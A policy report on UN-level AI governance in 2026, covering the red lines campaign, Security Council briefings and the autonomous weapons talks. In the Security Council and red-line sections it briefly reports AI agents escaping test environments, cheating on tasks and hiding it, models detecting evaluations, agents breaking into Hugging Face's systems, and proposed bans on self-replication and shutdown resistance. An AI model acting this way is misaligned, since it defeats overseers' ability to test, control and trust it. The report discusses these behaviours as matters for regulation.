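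Joris de Mooij, who wrote the November proposal for the Center on International Cooperation, wants the Scientific Panel's work to guide both the consultations and the structure of the Dialogue. The Panel already has to present its findings at each Dialogue, but governments received its preliminary report only five days before they met in Geneva, when most had probably already written their speeches. Using the Panel's work from the start would mean choosing themes based on its evidence and discussing that evidence while governments can still change the text.

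This would be an improvement for safety groups. The Panel's first brief was on loss of control, which is not among the four areas of convergence, and diplomats can cite the Panel more safely than they can cite a campaign group. Some governments may resist for the same reason, particularly those that want the talks to focus on access and skills.

The schedule is also a difficulty, because the Panel's next annual report is not due until the May meeting. The co-chairs would have to start the consultations with the 2026 report and any briefs the Panel has already published. If the Panel waits until spring to release its best evidence on evaluation or incidents, governments may already have agreed on most of the wording.

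## The campaign for AI red lines and the briefing of diplomats

Outside the UN's formal sessions, safety groups can choose their own subject, speakers and guests. They have run a public campaign for international bans on the most dangerous AI, and held less publicised meetings where they explain the technology to diplomats. The campaign is much easier to follow because its organisers wanted publicity, which people who brief diplomats usually don't want.

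### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, who later became a co-chair of the Scientific Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, at a high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

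The Global Call for AI Red Lines is four paragraphs long. Its signatories acknowledge AI's potential, then warn that it could soon far surpass human capabilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, disinformation and mass unemployment. They add that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, and that many experts expect meaningful human control to become harder to maintain in the coming years. They ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

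More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the call by its launch. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists among them nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates, including Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. By mid-2026 the campaign listed over 300 people and 90 organisations.

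Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but the companies' chief executives did not, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

Scientists had asked for red lines before 2025. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes a March 2024 meeting in Beijing at which the Turing Award winners Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao called for them. A statement from that year, which many of the same people signed, was more specific than the 2025 call. According to Transformer, its signatories asked for bans on AI that copies itself, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks on its own, or deliberately does badly on tests.

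The campaign's website gives ten examples of possible red lines, six about how people use AI and four about what a system can do.

| Example | What governments would prohibit | Precedent given with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Letting AI decide on nuclear launches or other critical commands | Agreement between the United States and China |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability | None |
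| Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO's 2021 recommendation |
| Impersonation | Systems that make users believe they are dealing with a human | None |
| Children's safety | Making sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative contact with minors | None |
| Mass persuasion | Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts | None |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
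| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people to develop them | Biological and chemical weapons conventions |
| Self-replication | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation | Statements by Chinese and American scientists |
| Termination | Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them | A 2018 set of guidelines from experts and civil society |

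Governments have already accepted some of the red lines on how AI is used, at least in principle. But the campaign could cite only scientists and advocates in support of the lines on self-replication and termination, the two most closely related to the fear of losing control of AI.

National laws show a similar pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these jurisdictions mostly prohibit particular uses of general-purpose AI, and that about half of those prohibitions are in binding law. A ban on a capability instead requires the developer to show before release that its model cannot do the dangerous thing. Few governments have tried to write such a rule, so diplomats who want one have little national law to copy.

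The campaign wants any future treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, ways to verify that countries and companies comply, and an independent body to oversee it. National governments would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would write the auditing methods and check the results. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society said this institution needed "teeth", according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025).

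### Why the organisers left the lines open

The campaign does not endorse any of its ten examples. Its stated reason is that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together.

The organisers also kept the text broad because they wanted as many influential signatories as possible. In *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, a post and discussion on the forum LessWrong, an organiser explained that the call does not mention extinction because the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The organisers wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, since that would come before most of the worst outcomes and policymakers found it more concrete. Some of the team had expected to finish the project within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but it took seven months.

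According to InfoCom, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, argued at the launch that countries which cannot agree on what they want from AI should at least agree on what it must never do. This is a sensible place to start, but the signatories could want quite different bans, as with the requests for red lines at the Global Dialogue.

### What followed the launch

The organisers presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at UN headquarters on 25 September 2025. Over the next six months they held six workshops in five countries, and they say they have engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries. The campaign gives detailed attendance only for the London workshop, where 76 experts from 16 countries took part. The others were in New York, Singapore, Delhi and Paris. All these figures come from the campaign itself.

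The campaign also says that the same six dangers "surfaced independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the campaign convened all six workshops and four of the dangers were already among the eight examples in InfoCom's report of the launch. The other two match the examples the campaign has added since, so the workshops may have influenced its list. Mass surveillance is not among the six dangers, although UNESCO's member states had already called for a ban on it.

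UNESCO's network of civil society organisations and academics on AI ethics has a subgroup on red lines, which has been refining possible definitions. The campaign says the 2026 International AI Safety Report recognised red lines as an emerging idea in governance. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has begun to list ways to misuse AI, and the campaign thinks this list could be a basis for future red lines.

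Governments did much less. The campaign had set out several steps that could lead to an agreement, which the table compares with what happened.

| Step the campaign suggested | What happened |
|---|---|
| Willing countries promote red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | France named AI safety as a priority of its G7 presidency, according to the campaign |
| The Scientific Panel publishes a brief on clear, verifiable red lines | The Panel's first brief, in September 2026, was about loss of control |
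| States endorse first red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026 | 86 countries signed a statement that relied on voluntary measures |
| The Global Dialogue lists red lines in an outcome document in July 2026 | The co-chairs' four areas of convergence did not include them |
| A General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement opens the way to treaty talks by the end of 2026 | In November Guterres and Barbados asked states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks |

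Russell called the Delhi summit's commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to turn them into binding law, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States signed the summit's statement after refusing to sign the previous summit's, though the weak text probably made signing easier.

Few governments, if any, appear to have formally adopted the campaign's demand. After a Security Council debate in September 2025, at which Bengio mentioned the call, Segerie wrote that almost all the Council's members favoured regulating AI or setting red lines. That is a broad category, since a country can favour regulation without supporting red lines. China, for example, told the Council that AI must remain under human control, which fits the campaign's aims but does not commit China to any particular prohibition.

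The campaign's account of its support is also generous. It names Premier Li Qiang of China, US Vice President Vance and Pope Francis as leaders who have backed binding international guardrails. But Francis died five months before the launch, and the head of the American delegation in Delhi said his country would "totally reject global governance of AI". The Finnish-Norwegian call of September 2026 is better evidence of support from governments. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, though it is a political call and not a treaty.

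In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, there is no international agreement on AI red lines. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* (in German) described the November appeal from Bridgetown as "not an agreement". Guterres gave countries another year to develop the framework, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). There is still no binding ban on autonomous weapons, though governments have discussed them for far longer than loss of control. Two days before Bridgetown, states extended the weapons talks until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

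### The Secretary-General's red lines

António Guterres opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 by naming safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities. A summary by IISD lists them without explaining them, so someone who read only the summary could think he had endorsed the campaign for red lines.

Guterres used the term "red lines" differently. Under that heading, he said in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* that AI must never strip people of dignity or entrench discrimination, and that humans must make the high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. He did not mention self-replication, shutdown or dangerous capabilities under that heading. The Global South Alliance used the term in a similar way in its submission to the Dialogue. A judge who relies too much on software could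 cross Guterres's red line without using any advanced AI.

Guterres did support some of what the campaign wants, but used other terms for it. His first priority, safety, included common baselines for frontier systems and shared methods for verifying their risks. Later in the speech he called for a legal ban on autonomous weapons, though this was not one of his four priorities. In the Security Council in September 2025, he had asked for the same ban and said AI must never make prohibited weapons easier to acquire. Segerie described those remarks as a call for red lines, though the passages he quotes do not contain the term.

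The campaign may have helped to make the phrase "red lines" familiar at the UN. But Guterres had called for a ban on autonomous weapons long before the campaign began, and his Geneva definition draws more on human rights than on AI safety. In Bridgetown he asked for independent checks on advanced models and for countries to report serious incidents across borders. Safety groups also want these measures, though they are not prohibitions.

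### Briefings, training and side events

The less public work is mostly helping missions that have no AI specialist, and demand for it has grown quickly. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's yearly debate raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In a small mission, the person who drafted the passage on AI may have started reading about the subject that same month.

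The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance mainly provides this kind of help, through courses and live demonstrations. AI Safety Connect focuses on events, which it holds twice a year. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes launched it at the Paris summit in early 2025.

The missions of Singapore, Canada and Brazil and the UN Development Programme co-hosted its first UN event, in September 2025, according to Electronics Media. Such co-hosts help a young organisation because an ambassador is more likely to accept an invitation from another ambassador than from an unfamiliar charity. Bengio and the physicist Anthony Aguirre spoke about the hazards of AI agents, and one panel covered red lines, the Communications of the ACM reported. The organisers of the red lines campaign presented their call there, and The Future Society helped organise both the campaign and the event.

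That night AI Safety Connect held a reception from nine until midnight at the Yale Club, a few streets from the UN. According to its event page, 187 people attended (AI Safety Connect, 2025). The page does not show how many were diplomats or whether any of them changed their minds.

The group's session in Delhi in February 2026 better shows what governments want from such meetings. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said that small states cannot set the rules for AI systems built elsewhere, but can turn scientific findings into policy. She compared this to aviation, where regulators set the minimum distance between aircraft only after research, testing and simulation. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. A World Bank vice-president suggested that poorer countries could learn by joining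 large technology companies in exercises that attack a system to find its weaknesses. All three accounts come from Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, which helped sponsor the session, asked instead for a slowdown in the race between leading laboratories. A minister from a country with no such laboratory can agree with him but has little AI development to slow down. The minister can build testing skills and a working regulator at home, so a safety group that offers help with those is more likely to get a second meeting.

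AI Safety Connect also holds some discussions in private, to build trust between people who would not speak frankly in public. This is reasonable, but outsiders have to rely on the group's own description of what the discussions achieve.

Safety groups also have competition at the UN. On 5 February 2026 the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, invited ambassadors, UN officials, companies and civil society to its New York office for a two-hour meeting on AI diplomacy. The Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes a discussion of how to make the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue effective and credible. The meeting was well timed, because the General Assembly voted on the Panel's members a week later. The UN programme for the Geneva Dialogue also lists an online side event on building AI safety skills in developing countries, run by two organisations that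 are not among the best-known safety groups.

This variety is good for small delegations. A diplomat who relies on one group for briefings tends to adopt its view of which risks matter, especially if the diplomat has no time to check it. Hearing about runaway agents from a safety group and about biased welfare software from a human rights group makes it easier to judge how much of a speech each deserves.

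### Could anyone define or verify the lines?

Critics of the red lines campaign first objected to its definitions. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader complained that the examples on self-replication and termination could cover harmless software, such as programs that work by copying and varying pieces of code, or control systems designed never to switch off. Another reader replied that people can still stop those systems with a few commands or by cutting the power, and that copying inside a closed program is very different from spreading across the internet. A careful drafter could probably write that distinction into a treaty.

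Self-improvement is harder to define. AI companies already use their models to write code and help train new ones, so a ban on systems that improve themselves "without explicit human authorization" depends on what counts as authorisation. A company could follow the wording but defeat its purpose by having one employee approve a hundred changes an hour without reading them. A reader suggested limiting the abilities of AI agents directly, measured, for instance, by how well they run a small business or manage a software project. That would be easier to test, but governments would have to agree on the score at which an agent becomes too dangerous.

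The campaign's longer example on cyberattacks has a similar difficulty. One part would prohibit releasing agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Whether an agent does this depends partly on how fast the defenders are, so the same agent could be prohibited one year and allowed the next.

The organisers accept that the boundaries are partly arbitrary, but say that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants also have to choose a number for acceptable risk. They argue that a clear limit is useful even if a slightly different one would have worked as well. A technical body could update the details as the science changes, without governments having to renegotiate the treaty. The organisers would start from the thresholds that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have written for themselves, and make them stricter and more consistent. *Global Call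 for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* notes that nothing currently prevents a company from setting its thresholds too high or having none.

This is a good answer to the charge that the lines are arbitrary, but aviation regulators have decades of accident records to work from, and nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control. The first numbers would therefore involve a lot of guesswork.

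At its launch, the campaign cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate. A reader objected that the convention has no means of verification, and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. An organiser replied that this was why the campaign demanded verification and enforcement, and promised to look at adding a caveat. The website now also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. This is a much better example, but the site still presents the biological convention as a success without the caveat.

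Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect than AI because they are physical objects. The closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chips that developers need in large numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is much stricter than anything the campaign has proposed. Its parties would not build superintelligent AI or permit work that materially advances towards it, and only they could own chips that might lead to it if unsupervised.

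The draft treaty also restricts some research, since counting chips would miss progress that comes from better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors from an international authority could check that countries respect such limits. It deliberately leaves open which research to prohibit, which would still need to be defined first.

Bans on what a model can do would be harder to verify than limits on chips, even if inspectors examined a company's records and monitored models after release. Inspectors would also have to rely on tests, and the Scientific Panel has warned that models may recognise when they are being tested.

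### Would the leading powers accept them?

Transformer predicted at the launch that the call would probably not lead to concrete rules, mainly because of American opposition. The prediction has been right so far. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

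The campaign first replies that rivals have agreed on dangerous technologies before, including during the Cold War. It calls red lines the "lowest common denominator" because no government benefits from a disaster that crosses its borders. The United States and China have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

Those examples show that the two governments can cooperate on AI when they choose to, but the cooperation was bilateral and limited to narrow questions. Some experts are not satisfied even with the nuclear commitment. In July 2026, a group including Nobel laureates called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026).

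The other reply is that the remaining countries could go ahead alone. The campaign points to the 1997 treaty banning landmines and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which smaller states and civil society achieved without the largest military powers. The landmine treaty is the more encouraging example, since many countries that joined had mines to give up. The nuclear treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, is a closer comparison for AI because in both cases a few countries hold nearly all of the technology.

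A coalition on AI would have leverage that the nuclear treaty lacks, because American companies want to sell their models abroad. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept security principles before they gain market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A large enough group of countries could use the same condition to enforce red lines without Washington's agreement, but they would have to be willing to refuse models that their own businesses and hospitals want.

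## Who is heard in the Security Council and in the autonomous weapons talks

The Security Council and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons both deal with AI as a matter of peace and security. Outsiders can speak in the Security Council only if a government invites them, usually for a few minutes, whereas campaigners have attended and spoken at the Geneva talks for more than ten years. The Geneva talks matter more because governments kept military AI out of Resolution 79/325, so the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue cannot discuss weapons. In both bodies, though, one powerful government can block a binding decision that nearly everyone else wants.

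### How the Council picks its speakers

Rule 39 of the Security Council's procedure lets the Council invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. The United States used the rule to bring in experts in December 2024, according to the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). In practice the presidency, which rotates monthly, picks the subject of its main event and the speakers. Another member can object to a speaker and ask for a vote, but nine of the 15 votes settle it and no veto applies.

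The Security Council has no application process for outside speakers. A safety group that wants to speak has to persuade the mission of one of the Council's 15 members, preferably months before that member takes over the presidency.

The non-profit Security Council Report, which follows the Council, counts the debate South Korea held in September 2025 as the Council's third formal meeting on AI (*High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). France held another a year later.

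| Date | Presidency | Chair | Outside briefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Foreign Secretary James Cleverly | Jack Clark, Anthropic; Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| December 2024 | United States | Secretary of State Antony Blinken | Yann LeCun, Meta; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University |
| September 2025 | South Korea | President Lee Jae Myung | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal and LawZero; Yejin Choi, Stanford University |
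| September 2026 | France | Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot | Yoshua Bengio, Scientific Panel; Sam Altman, OpenAI; Dario Amodei, Anthropic; Clément Delangue, Hugging Face |

António Guterres briefed the first three meetings. Nine outsiders gave the other ten briefings, five as company employees and five as academics. None of the six safety groups active at the UN gave a briefing. The speakers closest to them were Bengio and Zeng, who share the groups' concerns about advanced AI.

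Before the December 2024 meeting, a United Nations notice listed "civil society representatives" as expected briefers. The two who came were Meta's chief AI scientist and a Stanford professor. The UN evidently uses the term broadly enough to cover almost anyone who does not work for a government, so a programme that lists civil society speakers may include no campaigners.

Council members also host Arria-formula meetings, which are informal and produce no decisions. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on AI, hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and Greece, France and South Korea held one on safe and trustworthy AI in April 2025. The host chooses the guests here too, but less of its prestige is at stake, so it can risk inviting a small organisation.

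### What the briefers asked for

Bengio raised the Global Call for AI Red Lines in his first briefing, in September 2025. A year later he asked for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under a licensing system, a regulator can refuse to let a company train or release a model. Licensing is more practical than red lines because a regulator can start issuing licences before anyone has agreed on a full list of prohibitions.

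France had invited him as co-chair of the Scientific Panel. The panel is not allowed to recommend policy, so he was presumably giving his own opinion on licences, but a diplomat listening could easily have mistaken it for the panel's.

He told the Council that AI agents had recently done things that would be crimes if a person had done them. Some had got around the limits of their test environments, cheated on their tasks and tried to hide it. According to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad, he then said that AI companies admit their products could be catastrophic, have no convincing technical solution, and say they are racing to build stronger systems anyway. He said the race resulted from the companies' own choices and that everyone would lose it.

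Altman, who runs one of those companies, spoke next. He warned that people could lose control of the future to AI systems, or that a person, company or country could use the best models to impose its will on everyone else. He said that OpenAI had slowed its development in the past because of safety concerns, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

Amodei, speaking by video, said that AI could barely write a line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of Anthropic's code. He thought what he calls a "country of geniuses" in data centres might be only another year or two away, or less. He argued that the Council should be involved because biological weapons and loss of control were too serious to leave to economy and technology ministries.

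Delangue was there because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of his company, Hugging Face, that summer. He worried less about powerful AI than about who has it, since attackers, large companies and strong states may have better models than everyone else. During the break-in, Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This was awkward for the other speakers, because safeguards that stop criminals from using a model can also stop their victims from using it. Hugging Face makes money by making models widely available, so Delangue had a commercial reason to tell the story, but it is still a good example of the problem.

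The table lists the requests made at the 2026 meeting. The source for Amodei's requests is Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

| Briefer | Request |
|---|---|
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI |
| Altman | Standards for capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting, set by democratic governments |
| Amodei | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; common testing standards; stronger evaluation and verification; international reporting of serious incidents |
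| Delangue | More transparency across the industry |

Much of this overlaps with what safety groups had asked for in Geneva two months earlier. Altman and Amodei both asked the Council for incident reporting, which would apply to their own companies. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue had left it out of their areas of convergence. Bengio's request for licensing was the exception, because it would let someone outside the company refuse permission.

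### How governments answered

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, and he advised governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. He added that rapid progress was no reason to hold AI back or restrict it through new global structures, according to *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24. Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

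Kratsios was right that most governments do not understand frontier AI, but this is not an argument against an international body in itself, which could employ experts that a small country cannot afford. In an IPS Journal essay, a former chief of staff at the OECD proposes roughly such an institution, with its own independent technical staff and the budget to support them.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and asked countries to give development and security equal weight. He was much more supportive of international rules than Kratsios, but his proposals would not require Chinese developers to submit models for testing. In 2023 China had told the Council that AI must not become a "runaway horse", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

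The United States and China were meanwhile holding bilateral talks on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping the next day. The two governments with the most advanced AI seem willing to discuss its dangers, but they prefer to do so without the other 13 members of the Council.

Russia's objection has been about the venue. Before the 2025 debate, it was concerned that the Council might pre-empt other UN processes, including the expert group on autonomous weapons, according to Security Council Report. Fourteen months later, Russia reportedly kept that group from getting a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which casts doubt on whether its earlier concern came from wanting the group to succeed.

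In 2025, Council members agreed fairly widely that AI could help with peacekeeping but could also endanger peace, and African members pressed for help with the digital divide. Members disagreed about whether the Council should do much about AI or leave it to the General Assembly and specialised forums. They also disagreed about whether governance should be central or national, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

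Britain and France were the most receptive in 2026. France's Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and called for an international framework. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. No member of the G20 has a formal veto, but only the larger economies have a seat.

The meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. None of the four formal meetings appears to have led to a Council resolution on AI or to a presidential statement, which has less force but needs the consent of all 15 members. The United States opposed global regulation on principle and would have vetoed any resolution that imposed obligations. A mild statement on sharing information about incidents might have been possible, since the United States and China were already discussing something similar.

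### Company heads as witnesses

The same essay in IPS Journal criticized the choice of briefers. Three of the four ran AI companies and were calling for a slowdown while racing to build more powerful systems. Apart from member states' representatives, nobody from civil society or the Global South spoke, and no women did. France could have included a woman by inviting Ressa, who was already co-chairing the Panel.

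These facts are correct, and the part about civil society applies to all four formal meetings. The 2026 line-up was worse than earlier ones in other respects. Until then, academics had made up at least half of the outside briefers, and two of the six had been women. Of all nine briefers, only Zeng worked outside North America and Europe, if Delangue's Franco-American company counts as Western.

The essay also criticised the briefings for leaving out jobs, inequality, discrimination and young people's mental health, while speakers spent most of their time on the technology and how to repair it. Some of this follows from the Council's mandate, which is peace and security. A debate on employment would have strengthened the argument of members who think the Council should leave AI to others.

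Miliband's speech partly answered the complaint, though he was not responding to it. He told the Council that technology leaders were saying plainly that governments could not leave the prevention of catastrophe to them, and he said the leaders were right. A warning about OpenAI's products is easier to dismiss when it comes from an NGO than when it comes from the head of OpenAI. The Council also had a particular reason to hear from Altman and Delangue, who ran the two companies involved in that summer's break-in.

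But a witness with inside knowledge is most useful when asked difficult questions, and Council members mostly read out prepared statements. Nobody was there to challenge Altman on what OpenAI had known about its agents, or to say which rules the companies had left off their lists. The omission was avoidable, since a fifth briefer would have taken about ten minutes. It also gave governments that distrust the safety agenda a reason to see that agenda as the industry's own.

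The Council sometimes hears other kinds of speakers on technology. On 24 November 2026, it held an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argued there that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Three days earlier, governments in Geneva had put off a decision on that issue.

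### Weapons talks that one state can block

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. After someone switches it on, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a human chooses each target, and some autonomous weapons use no AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

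The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. The ICRC doubts that anyone can reliably do this with a weapon whose effects are hard to predict. The UN human rights office has also warned that armed groups and criminals could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people. Governments have not agreed on which autonomous weapons to prohibit and how to restrict the rest.

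Talks on an autonomous weapons agreement have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would fit well. A group of governmental experts has worked on the subject since 2016, after several years of informal meetings.

Campaign groups can register as observers, listen to the public sessions, speak and hand out papers. They can also talk to delegates in the corridors, which is often more useful. They cannot take part in decisions, which the member countries make by consensus. A proposal passes unless a country formally objects, and a single country can block it without having allies or offering an alternative.

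This also affects proposals that never reach a decision. Diplomats who want an agreement remove whatever they expect the most reluctant government to reject, so the text is often weak by the time anyone formally objects.

One advantage of the consensus rule is that any protocol that passes will have the consent of the countries that build the weapons. A ban without Russia or the United States would leave many of the most advanced systems untouched. Countries can relax the rule without giving it up. The IPS Journal essay mentions the OECD's work against bribery, where assessments of a country pass under "consensus minus one", so a single government cannot block them. This would probably not be enough for autonomous weapons, because at least three governments have opposed the treaty plan.

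### What the campaigners contributed

The main outside group is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that began its campaign in 2013. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. The ICRC asks for almost the same thing, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest.

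Officials and many governments now divide the problem into these two parts. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke in November 2026 of an instrument to "prohibit and regulate" the weapons. The coalition cannot claim sole credit, since the ICRC reached a similar position and has far better access to defence ministries.

The phrase "meaningful human control" is easier to trace. Article 36, a British group in the coalition, introduced it in 2013, and diplomats were soon arguing about it in Geneva. American officials preferred "human judgement", which requires less of the weapon's operator. The Global Call for AI Red Lines later applied the phrase "meaningful human control" to AI in general.

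The Future of Life Institute has mostly contributed publicity and support from scientists. In 2015 it published an open letter in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond human control. Two years later it worked with Stuart Russell on *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny drones that hunt down people, and campaigners showed it at a side event during the Geneva talks. These efforts made it harder for governments to dismiss the subject as science fiction, but did little to change the minds of those that already took the weapons seriously and wanted them.

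After the November 2026 conference, Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, complained that states were content to keep talking "for the 14th year" while the weapons enabled atrocities, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### Majorities in the General Assembly

A single objection can stop the Geneva talks, so supporters of a treaty also went to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later it adopted another, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions, which led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025.

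The United States voted for both resolutions. In November 2025, however, it joined Russia in opposing a third, which passed by 156 to 5 in the First Committee, where all member states take up disarmament before the Assembly's final vote. In October 2026 the committee went further and called on governments to negotiate an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC counted 163 states in support of that call.

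The majority was already very large in 2023 and has hardly grown since. The text has become stronger, but one of the most important countries has moved from supporting it to opposing it. Campaigners are right that the support of 163 states shows how isolated the opponents are, but most of those states do not make the weapons and give up little by voting for a resolution.

Governments have also begun to discuss military AI that is not itself a weapon, such as software that helps commanders choose targets. The Netherlands and South Korea drafted a General Assembly resolution on it, which passed on 24 December 2024 and affirmed that international law applies to all military uses of AI. A separate series of summits covers responsible military AI. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, governments mostly discussed military AI in terms of autonomous weapons until 2023, when their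 interest widened. The wider discussion is useful, but governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons could also use it to move the subject out of the treaty talks.

### The November 2026 decision

Guterres set 2026 as his target for a treaty. Nakamitsu said he had wanted governments to negotiate and conclude a binding instrument by the end of the year, though some news reports describe the target as a deadline for starting negotiations. His goal was ambitious for a forum that had spent a decade without agreeing to start negotiations. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to set another date.

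The Convention's members held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva in November. The expert group had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, which gave some reason for hope, but it had left open whether the instrument should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that countries now begin formal treaty negotiations.

The governments that wanted a treaty asked for a mandate to "negotiate", but they did not get it. Early on Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to keep working until 2028, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times. Over the next two years the expert group is to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Under this weaker mandate diplomats can draft and argue over a text, but no government has promised that the result will be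 binding.

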